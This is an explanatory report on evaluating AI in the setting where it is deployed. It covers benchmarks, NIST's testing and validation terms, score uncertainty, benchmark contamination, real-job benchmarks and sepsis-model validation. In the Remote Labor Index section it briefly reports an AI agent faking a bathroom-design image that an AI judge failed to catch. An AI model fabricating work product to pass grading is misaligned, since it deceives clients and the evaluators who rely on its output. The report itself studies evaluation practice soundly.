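# Evaluating AI in the Setting Where It Will Be Used, and the Role of NIST

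## Benchmarks, AI systems and the places where they are used

Evaluating AI in the setting where it will be used means testing it on the work and with the people an institution intends it for. The better-known kind of testing gives many models the same questions and ranks them by score. Institutions that want to buy AI tend to rely on these scores because the scores are numerical and easy to produce in quantity, as Schwartz and Waters observe in *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026). In the United States, much of the effort to give both kinds of testing a common basis involves the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency.

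Take an agency that pays disability benefits. Every week it receives 1,000 claims, each with a file of forms, medical letters and earlier decisions, and it wants AI to write a one-page summary of each file for the caseworker who decides the claim. Three models are on offer, a model being the trained AI itself, before anyone builds it into a product or a job. The agency has this table in front of it:

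| Model | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) | Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in many languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 95% | 91% |
| B | 90% | 94% | 92% |
| C | 84% | 91% | 88% |

The scores are invented, but the benchmarks are real. NIST used the same three to study the uncertainty in the scores of 22 leading language models. All three are generic benchmarks. A generic benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and people use it to compare models without regard to any one user's setting. Software usually marks the answers, often with a second language model as the grader. According to the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, evaluation is automated because this can handle large numbers of results and treats different models alike.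 In NIST's January 2026 notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its centre for frontier AI recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but adds that they cannot meet every evaluation objective.

None of the columns contains a benefit claim. The scores may still be useful, but even if they measured scientific reasoning perfectly, they would be scores for the model alone, and the agency's caseworkers will not use the model by itself.

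### Four things to test

The caseworker uses an AI system, which is a model together with its instructions, data sources, tools, interface and safeguards. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, a 2025 survey of evaluation practice, makes the same distinction, using "system" for a model inside an application and "model" for the components independent of any deployment. An evaluator can test the model, the system, how people work with the system, or the result for the agency and its claimants, and the numbers will differ. In the table below, which is also invented, the agency's software supplier has saved money by passing the model only the first 30 pages of each file.

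| What the agency tests | What it counts | Per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Summaries that omit a material fact when the model gets the whole file | 40 |
| The AI system | Summaries that omit a material fact when the model gets 30 pages | 88 |
| The system with its users | Omissions that the caseworker does not catch | 44 |
| The outcome | Claims decided wrongly because of an omission | 11 |

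Of the 1,000 files, 100 are longer than 30 pages, and in 50 of those the deciding medical letter is in the part that the model never receives. The model omits something material from 4% of the other 950 summaries, or 38, which brings the total to 88 summaries with omissions. Caseworkers compare each summary with its file and catch half of the omissions, so they miss 44. In a quarter of these, the missing fact would have changed the decision.

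Eleven wrong decisions a week may be fewer than were made before the AI system was introduced. Suppose that caseworkers reading the files unaided missed enough to decide 15 claims a week wrongly. The uplift, or the difference between what people achieve with an AI system and what they achieve without it, is then four fewer wrong decisions a week.

If only the model improves, dropping material facts from 2% of summaries instead of 4%, wrong decisions fall from 11 to about 9. If only the 30-page limit is lifted, they fall to 5. If only the caseworkers' checking changes, because they come to trust the summaries and catch just one omission in ten, wrong decisions rise to 20, which is worse than having no AI. The agency's benchmark scores help only with choosing a better model, and only if models that are better at science questions are also better at summarising medical files. Real figures would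 not multiply so neatly, because the catch rate would differ between kinds of error. A letter that is missing altogether, for example, is probably harder to notice than a wrong date.

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) expresses an AI system's behaviour in use, B, as a function of three things, B = f(M, S, C). M is the model's weights, the numbers set by training; S is the scaffolding around the model, such as prompts, memory, document search and screen design; and C is the context, including the users, the field of work and the arrangements for oversight. The paper describes two hypothetical medical deployments of the same model. One passes a clinician's question straight to the model, while the other requires the model to collect the patient's history, current medications and allergies before it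 recommends anything. When a clinician asks about a drug interaction, the first deployment gives an answer and the second requests the missing facts. Because M is identical in both, no test of M alone could detect this difference.

This argument is about what an evaluator can infer, and it leaves open how large the differences are in practice. If the agency would put models A and B into the same software, for the same caseworkers, then only M varies, and comparing the models may well help it choose. Vishwarupe and colleagues provide some evidence of how large the differences can be. They ran three frontier models under four scaffolds and had coders rate 180 transcripts without knowing which scaffold had produced them. A prompt telling the model to help users check its answers raised one model's rating to the top of the scale and left another's unchanged. The agency therefore has to test the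 model and the software together, rather than score them separately and add up the results.

The same authors reviewed 16 benchmarks and found none that scored whether an answer helps the user check it. This matters in the benefits example, where a caseworker will catch more omissions if the summary gives a page number for every fact.

The outcome needs its own row because a system can serve its users well and still change little for the institution. If claims wait six weeks for a medical examination, a caseworker who gets through files in half the time does not get anyone paid sooner. Schwartz and Waters argue that developers can use benchmarks to answer their questions, such as whether a model can solve equations on a standard test, while managers want to know whether a tool makes extra work for their staff or shifts liability onto them. The agency's score table does not cover these questions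 about users and outcomes.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for describing evaluations, has separate labels for the model, the system, the outputs and the environment. Under its guidance, coders should not force an item under a single label, because real evaluations overlap. For example, an evaluator who tests a chatbot through its public website is testing a system, even if the results are reported as findings about the model.

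### Intended use, context of use and workflow

To test anything beyond the model, the agency has to state the system's intended use, meaning the task, users and conditions the system is intended for. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) gives an example from hiring. A publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees considers a vendor's tool that ranks applicants for safety-critical controller posts. It limits the intended use to ranking applicants before the interview and supporting the human resources staff who screen applications. The benefits agency might describe its own intended use as "a one-page summary for a trained caseworker who has the full file open and who decides the claim". This rules out giving claimants the summary as an explanation of their case, and refusing a claim on the summary alone.

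Context of use is a wider notion. In the glossary of a report on a pilot evaluation, NIST (2025) took its definition from ISO 9241-11, the international standard on usability. Context comprises "users, goals, tasks, resources" and the technical, physical, social, cultural and organisational environments in which people use a system. It can also include the system's interactions with other products and services. The standard defines usability in relation to particular users, goals and contexts, and NIST has applied the same thinking to AI.

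For the benefits agency, context includes the poor quality of scanned letters, the languages in which claimants write, and the number of claims a caseworker must close in a day. Holmes and colleagues would add incentives, institutional norms and the likely variants of use. One likely variant is that a caseworker with a quota to meet late on a Friday decides from the summary without opening the file. Although this isn't the intended use, it is part of the context of use. An institution can write down the intended use without investigating, but it has to investigate the context, partly by talking to staff, because policy documents seldom mention informal workarounds and time pressure.

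A workflow is the sequence of steps, people and decisions through which an institution gets a piece of work done. It is the part of the context that an evaluator can draw as a diagram. Here a clerk scans the file, the system writes the summary, a caseworker reads it and decides, a supervisor rechecks one decision in twenty, and the claimant may appeal. The AI's position in that sequence affects what it does to the work. Holmes and colleagues note that a tool that ranks job applicants can influence reviewers through both its scores and the order in which applications appear, since busy people tend to settle on the ones at the top. Even an accurate summary could have a similar effect. If it opens with "previous claim refused", the caseworker reads the rest of the file with that in mind.

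### Verification and validation

NIST groups the ways of checking an AI system under the name TEVV, which stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. These words overlap in ordinary speech, and NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) explains how they relate. The draft is an outline for a future voluntary standard, an agreed technical document that nobody must follow unless a law or contract says so. Evaluation is the broadest term and covers any documented way of determining how far something meets a set of criteria. Testing is one method of evaluation that follows a strictly specified and repeatable procedure, such as counting how many inputs from a dataset get the expected response. Interviewing caseworkers would be evaluation, but not testing in this sense.

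Verification checks whether a system meets the specification its builders worked from. Validation, as NIST defines it following the quality-management standard ISO 9000, is confirmation by objective evidence that the system fulfils the requirements for a "specific intended use or application". Suppose the agency's contract asked for a summary of at most one page, produced within ten seconds from the first 30 pages of the file. An engineer could verify all of that without meeting a caseworker, and the system in the example would pass. But if the agency required summaries to include the deciding facts, the system would fail validation, because its summaries of 50 long files a week omit them. Verification would not reveal this problem, because the fault is in the specification.

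As NIST points out in the outline, validation therefore requires knowledge of the use case, the context and the organisation's requirements. One party rarely has all of this knowledge. A model's developer understands the model but seldom sees how resellers and customers will use it, while the customer knows the requirements but lacks the technical insight. NIST also gives the example of an organisation that wants to know whether a system is secure but tests only the model. The findings leave out the infrastructure around the model, so they can't show whether the system as a whole is secure.

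Defence and other safety-critical fields have used the same pair of terms for longer. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) describes validation as confirming that a system fulfils its purpose in its operational environment "without causing unacceptable risk". Measurement cannot determine which risks are unacceptable, so somebody at the benefits agency has to decide whether 11 wrong decisions a week are acceptable, and whether the answer changes if most of them affect claimants with long medical histories, as the 30-page limit makes likely.

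The meaning of "TEVV" is not settled. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) reserves the term for a narrower tradition, rooted in formal software verification, whose practitioners look for guaranteed bounds on safety or performance, and finds it among the least common approaches at recent AI venues. NIST uses the term for the whole field. When NIST published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) as a draft in August, it was still asking for comments on the definitions of all four words. Validation is also easy to confuse with validity. An institution validates a system for a particular use, whereas validity is the degree to which the evidence supports a conclusion that somebody draws from a test result.

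### NIST and its AI centre

NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce, and its founding statute, according to PolicyRisk's summary, establishes it as a science, engineering, technology and measurement laboratory. It is not a regulator, so it does not license AI systems or fine their makers, and the AI standards it helps write are voluntary. According to NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation* page, its experience with AI began in the late 1960s with automated fingerprint identification, and it has since carried out hundreds of evaluations of thousands of systems, mostly for accuracy and robustness. Fingerprint identification suits such evaluations because two prints either come from the same finger or do not, and police forces in different cities need much the same answer. What makes a good summary of a benefit claim depends far more on who will read it and why, and NIST writes on the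 same page that "context is crucial" to how one measures a system.

The two relevant parts of NIST are the Information Technology Laboratory and the AI centre. The laboratory is one of NIST's permanent research laboratories, listed with those for materials, engineering and communications in NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. The AI centre is a separate unit with a narrower brief. Under its current remit, it is the AI industry's main point of contact in the government, makes voluntary agreements with developers, and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as those useful for cyberattacks or chemical weapons. The two cooperate on voluntary standards, according to SSTI's report on the Commerce Department's announcement of the centre's first renaming.

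The centre has had three names. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (ARI, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name reflects an executive order of 29 September 2026, in which President Trump told the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" wherever it had written "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" (Hendrix, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, 2026). US agencies now use the new terms for systems as different as fingerprint matchers and chatbots, but this report uses "AI".

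## What a benchmark score can and cannot show

Suppose the benefits agency picks model A because it has the highest score on graduate-level science questions. Written out, the reasoning has four premises:

1. The score is accurate, so model A really does answer about 93% of such questions correctly.
2. The score reflects the ability in the benchmark's description, here scientific reasoning.
3. That ability carries over to the agency's own task of summarising claim files.
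4. Better summaries lead to better decisions on claims.

Therefore, the agency should adopt model A.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If the agency were 80% confident in each premise, given that the earlier ones were true, it would be 41% confident in all four together (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If any premise were false, the score would no longer be a reason to choose model A, though model A could still be a good choice.

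### How accurate the score is

A benchmark has a limited number of questions, so the score depends partly on which questions happen to be in it. Say a model answers 80 of 100 sampled questions correctly. If each answer counts as 1 or 0, the standard deviation of the results is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. Dividing this by the square root of the number of questions gives a standard error of 0.4 / √100 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 72% to 88%. To halve the standard error, the evaluator would need 400 questions.

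Whether this is the right calculation depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) separates two quantities that a single percentage tends to conflate. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the benchmark's fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all potential questions similar to those.

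Suppose the model always gets 60 of the 100 questions right and gets each of the other 40 right half the time. Its average is still 80%. Of the 0.16 variance in its results, 0.06 now comes from differences between questions and 0.10 from the model's inconsistency on the same question. Repeating the test reduces only the second part.

| Standard error, in percentage points | One run | Ten runs | Unlimited runs |
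|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Generalized accuracy | 4.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

Repeating the test can't remove all uncertainty about generalized accuracy, because a different set of 100 questions might have been harder. The usual formula gives an uncertainty of 4 points, which is right for a single run if the evaluator wants to know generalized accuracy, but too cautious if benchmark accuracy is enough. NIST's *New Report*, a web summary of the publication, notes that some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

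Models A and B may be such a pair. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so the standard errors for their scores of 93% and 90% are about 1.8 and 2.1 points, and the standard error of the difference is about 2.8 points. A lead of 3 points is therefore weak evidence that A would do better on new questions of the same kind. Comparing the models question by question would be more precise, since both answered the same questions, but the agency's table contains only the total scores.

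Keller and colleagues also tried the generalized linear mixed model, a technique that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. It estimates each AI model's underlying capability and each question's difficulty from the same set of results. They applied it to 22 AI models on the three benchmarks in the agency's table. The estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the simple averages but had narrower confidence intervals. However, the method requires more assumptions about the data, only some of which can be checked.

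The technique also shows when similar average scores come with different problems for a user. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables of data and the other about whether logical arguments are valid. The models' results varied more from question to question on the table problems. On the logical arguments, a model was more likely to answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next.

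Standard errors do not cover mistakes that push all the results in one direction. In February 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI upgraded the software it uses to run models on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Scores rose significantly although the models had not changed, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page. The treatment of refusals can matter even more. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA-Diamond, but only 55.56% when the evaluators counted refusals as failures, which took it from second place to 94th. The lower score is more relevant to an institution whose staff ask about the subjects that trigger refusals.

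### Accuracy and consistency

If a model has a 90% chance of completing a task and its attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds five times in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%. This matters to the agency if the system has to summarise a file five times as new evidence arrives during a claim, or if a single claim involves five steps that all have to go right.

However, independence is a strong assumption. Two models could both be 90% accurate, but one always fails on the same tenth of files, say those with handwritten letters, while the other fails at random on one attempt in ten, whatever the file. If each model attempts every file five times, the first gets 90% of files right every time and the second only 59%. With the first model, the agency could send handwritten files straight to a caseworker. It could not do the same with the second, because any file might be the one that fails.

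Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks, draws on over 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. The researchers ran each task five times. They divide reliability into consistency, robustness to changes such as a reworded request, predictability (whether the model can recognise when it is likely to fail) and safety (how much harm its failures do). Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only marginally. The researchers call their findings preliminary because they used a limited set of benchmarks. They also found that wrong answer keys distort measurements of reliability more than measurements of accuracy, since a model that is confidently right looks overconfident if the key is wrong.

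In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each model tried every question six times. From these attempts, the researchers calculated the chance that a model would answer each of the four variants correctly four times out of four, for 16 correct answers in a row.

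| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all four tries at one question | Right on all 16 tries across a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is 6.6 points on a single try and 29.4 points over 16. Even so, the models did much better than they would have if their tries were independent. At 97.8% per try, GPT-6.2 Astra would then get all 16 right only 70% of the time. Its failures were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall on the strictest measure came from questions that a model never got right, and the other half from questions that it got right only sometimes. So 90% accuracy may mean the 59% in the first example,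 but the agency can find out only by repeating the test.

The absolute failure rates in the table are higher than they would be for easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed. Individual human testers also made mistakes, answering correctly 90.8% of the time on the final set of original questions, before rewording.

How much consistency an institution needs depends on who checks the output. The Princeton researchers suggest that 90% accuracy may be enough for a system that assists a person but too little for one that acts alone. They also point out that accuracy gives every failure the same weight. Among the agency's summaries, one that misspelt a street name would count the same as one that left out the medical letter that decides the case.

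### Whether the score reflects the named ability

The property a test is meant to measure is called its construct, and a benchmark's name does not reliably identify it. Keller and colleagues estimated how difficult each GPQA-Diamond question was for 22 models and found only a weak relationship with the difficulty the question writers had assigned. Questions labelled expert level were typically no harder for the models than those labelled hard for undergraduates. The "graduate-level" in GPQA's name describes the people who find the questions difficult, and may be a poor guide to what a model has to do to answer them.

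A model can also do well because it saw the answers in training, which is known as contamination. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, took its problems from bugs reported and fixed in 12 open-source projects. A model receives the bug report and the faulty code and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems and kept 500 as the Verified set. Developers adopted it widely, and for a time it was a strong signal of progress.

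OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting the score in February. The best result had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark were the cause. It audited 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details missing from the bug report, such as a particular function name, and others checked for fixes to different bugs.

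These 138 problems were the ones a model had difficulty solving, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 flawed problems out of the benchmark's 500. If a capable programmer would fail all 82 without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be about 84%, close to what the best models had already scored.

OpenAI then tested for contamination by using one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over up to 15 turns per problem. For certain problems, all three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement. In one example, Google's model gave both from the problem's ID number alone. An OpenAI model had also solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included an option from the project's release notes that the hidden tests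 required but the bug report did not mention.

The two faults compound each other. A model that remembers the original fix can pass a flawed test that a good programmer who has never seen the fix would fail. The score then partly measures memory, although the benchmark is named for software engineering. OpenAI found that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen, but it did not estimate how many points this added to any model's score, so anyone comparing two scores can't subtract the effect.

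Private questions reduce the risk. For this reason, NIST began testing some models in July 2026 on data that their developers could not access, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports. The agency can write private questions from its confidential claim files, which are unlikely to be in any model's training data.

### The case for generic benchmarks

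Despite these faults, generic benchmarks have advantages, beginning with cost. An institution can read published scores for free because developers and independent testers have already paid for the runs. Those runs are no longer always cheap. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task to reach first place on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. But thousands of buyers can use the results of one run, whereas a test built around the agency's claims is useful only to the agency.

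Generic benchmarks let buyers compare models on equal terms. If every institution tested different models on different files, nobody could tell whether a score of 85% at one was better than 80% at another. A common set of questions solves this problem if the surrounding software and scoring rules are also the same.

A third advantage is early warning, because evaluators can run a benchmark on the day a model comes out, before anyone has chosen a use for it. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models with downloadable weights score about the same on cybersecurity as the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. A bank could use this lag to roughly estimate how soon attackers will be able to run models as capable as today's best on their own machines, which it could not learn by testing its own customer service assistant.

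NIST's draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, describes a similar purpose for benchmarks. It focuses on measuring what models can do, but notes that many of its practices also apply to other properties, such as robustness. It separates evaluations that suit automated benchmarks from those that need other methods, and advises evaluators to qualify claims based on the results. When NIST published the draft, it asked readers when automated benchmarks are more or less useful than other kinds of evaluation, so it did not regard that question as settled. The comment period closed on 31 March 2026. A best-practice document issued in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still linked to the initial draft, and no final version appears to have come out since.

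The most important argument for generic benchmarks is that scores on different tasks tend to rise together. If they do, a model's score on a science benchmark is some evidence of how well it summarises. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) put the share at 90% for 19 models on 5 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that one capability number per model predicted its scores on many tests well.

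This is good evidence that a generic score helps to separate strong models from weak ones. The score is much less useful for choosing between strong models. Suppose that general capability explains 75% of the variation in summarising skill across all models. Its contribution might have a standard deviation of 10 points, compared with about 5.8 for everything else. On a shortlist of strong models, the standard deviation for general capability might be only 2 points. If everything else varies as much as before, general capability explains only about 11% of the differences in summarising. The agency can use the benchmarks to reject a model that scores 40%, but a choice between 90% and 93% depends mostly on things the benchmarks leave out.

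The pattern has exceptions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found almost no correlation (0.04) between scores on a coding test and scores on a test of difficult general knowledge. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that one model may be better than another in one field and worse in a different field. It cites an analysis that found a second factor, which linked strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

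A model that can answer graduate-level science questions may still struggle to read a letter, though an employer needn't test for this in a person who can answer them. Across 19 kinds of question, Kelly and colleagues found that those harder for people tended to be easier for models (a correlation of −0.64). Models almost always solved the logical deductions on which people did worst, while reading text in images was among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models. About 73% of the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception. The agency's files are full of poorly scanned letters, so this finding is more relevant to it than any score in its table.

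### Benchmarks made from real jobs

One response is to build benchmarks from work that clients have paid for. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, has 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and three human evaluators compare its output with the work of the professional who originally did the job. The automation rate is the share of projects on which a majority judge that a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good. The projects took the professionals a median of 11.5 hours, and the evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time.

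In October 2025, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index had an automation rate of 2.5%. On OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark from the same period, models were close to human parity on tasks common to many professions, such as writing and web search. Both benchmarks used realistic work, but GDPval tested separate tasks, while the Remote Labor Index tested whole projects, where one corrupt file or missing component is enough for a client to reject the result.

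The rate then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November. The rise came partly from better models and partly from how the agents were equipped. By July, the evaluators were giving each agent over 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, a budget ($150 for Fable 5), and a second AI agent to criticise the work before submission. These figures therefore describe a well-equipped AI system, and an institution with fewer tools or a smaller budget should expect lower rates. An institution that had ruled out automating such projects because of the 2025 figure would have needed to reconsider within a year.

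The index takes many hours to run because people must grade the work. Three evaluators need about 131 hours between them to grade one agent on the 230 projects that the makers keep private for testing, at an average of 11.4 minutes per judgement. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge instead, after calibrating it on earlier models. The judge ranked the models largely correctly, but it gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, where human evaluators gave 6.3%. One reason for the gap is that the judge and the agents it grades lack the same skills. For example, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design, and an evaluator had to open the 3D model to notice.

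Benchmarks like this are much closer to paid work in general, but they may still be far from a particular institution's work. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that involve dealing with a client or working in a team, and the benefits agency's caseworkers do both. The index also measures whether AI can replace a professional, while the agency wants to know whether AI can help one.

Two benchmarks built from real jobs can also disagree. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) covers Agents' Last Exam, a UC Berkeley benchmark on which agents completed about one task in four. Claude Fable 5 completed 22.0% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 24.0%. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 had led GPT-5.5 by 15.8% to 6.3%. Part of the difference comes from Fable 5's safeguards, which rerouted some of the Agents' Last Exam tasks to a weaker model, but Fable 5 had no lead even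 on the tasks it handled itself. A buyer comparing the two models would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two tests.

The surest way for an institution to learn whether a model can do its work is to test the model on that work. Epoch AI did this with 11 tasks from its staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average. Of the two, only GPT-6 Astra also shared first place on Epoch's general capability index at the time. In November, Hong tested six models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), including the two that then led the index, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. The index was thus a fair guide to which models to try but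 a poor guide to whether any of them was good enough. The sample is small, with 11 tasks from one research organisation, but it consists of tasks that matter to Epoch.

### From better performance to better outcomes

The last premise is that doing the task better improves the result for the institution. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the first-order effects of an AI system, such as whether its output is accurate, from second-order effects, such as changes in how people work. It argues that benchmarks can measure only first-order effects, because no users are present to interpret the output and act on it. It adds that benchmarks rarely define adequate performance for a given purpose.

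*Reality Check* is a position paper and does not measure how often better output fails to produce better outcomes. That probably depends on how much happens between the output and the outcome. If software sorts incoming post by claim number and nobody handles it again before it is filed, fewer sorting errors mean fewer lost letters, so testing accuracy comes close to testing the outcome. With the agency's summaries, a caseworker's checking and judgement come between the output and the decision, as do the costs that determine how the agency runs the system.

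Those costs can reverse the ranking. Suppose model A omits material facts from only 2% of the text it receives, but is so expensive that the supplier's 30-page limit stays in place. As in the earlier calculation, that leads to about 9 wrong decisions a week. Now suppose model C omits material facts from 6% of files, but is cheap enough to read every page. That produces 60 faulty summaries a week. If caseworkers again miss half of them, and a quarter of those lead to wrong decisions, the total is between 7 and 8 a week, so the agency would do better with model C even though it scored lowest on all three benchmarks.

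## Why the same model performs differently from one institution to another

The benefits agency's 11 wrong decisions a week depend on its own claims, software and caseworkers. An agency in another state that bought the same model would get a different figure, and would need to know why before relying on the first agency's tests. Sometimes the results differ because of the settings. In other cases the evaluators tested different products or counted errors differently, and the setting may have little to do with the difference. The best evidence is on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because hundreds of US hospitals use it and independent researchers have tested it at several of them.

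### A different mix of cases

Two agencies use the same software to flag files that lack a medical letter. Its sensitivity is 90%, so it flags 90% of the files that lack a letter. Its specificity is also 90%, so it does not flag 90% of the complete files. One agency handles mostly new claims, and 20% of its files lack a letter. The other handles mostly renewals, and only 2% of its files lack one.

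| Per 1,000 files | 20% lack a letter | 2% lack a letter |
|---|---|---|
| Files lacking a letter | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 180 | 18 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 69% | 16% |

If p is the share of cases that are positive, the formula is:

share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

This gives 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%, for the first agency and 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098), or 16%, for the second. The software's error rates are the same at both agencies, but the second has so many complete files that false alarms on a tenth of them far outnumber the real cases.

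A model's performance can also vary between hospitals. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The model, from the medical-records company Epic Systems, scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes. At each health system, the researchers set the alarm threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The AUROC in the table is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

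| Health system | AUROC | Patients with sepsis | Specificity | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.5% | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 96% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the best AUROC and specificity, but its alarms were correct less often than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. With Oregon's sepsis rate, the formula shows that about 51% of MetroHealth's alarms would be correct, instead of 20%.

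The formula optimistically assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from place to place. Very ill patients without sepsis can look much like patients with it, so distinguishing the two is harder in a hospital with many such patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. The AUROC was 0.95 among emergency patients whom staff had classed as less urgent, but 0.74 among those needing immediate attention. This fits the table above, where the two lowest AUROCs come from Michigan and Oregon, the systems that contributed data only from large referral hospitals with complex cases.

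### Differently recorded inputs

Epic advises hospitals to disregard a patient's scores during the first hour unless a complete blood count, a routine blood test, is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis within that hour without a blood count, compared with 10% at Emory. Wong, Currey and colleagues left these patients out of their analysis. If the researchers had counted these patients as missed, sensitivity would have fallen from 60% to 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. They note that hospitals differ in how consistently they can run the test early, depending on their workflows, patient numbers and laboratory access.

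For the benefits agencies, the equivalent might be a doctor's letter that reaches one agency as typed text and the other as a crooked scan.

### Different ways of counting

The original version of Epic's sepsis model became a standard example of a product that does worse in use than its maker reported. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They found an AUROC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of those cases (67%). It raised alarms in 6,971 stays, and about 12% of the alarms were right. Only 183 of the sepsis patients it identified had not received antibiotics in time, so it added little to what doctors were already doing.

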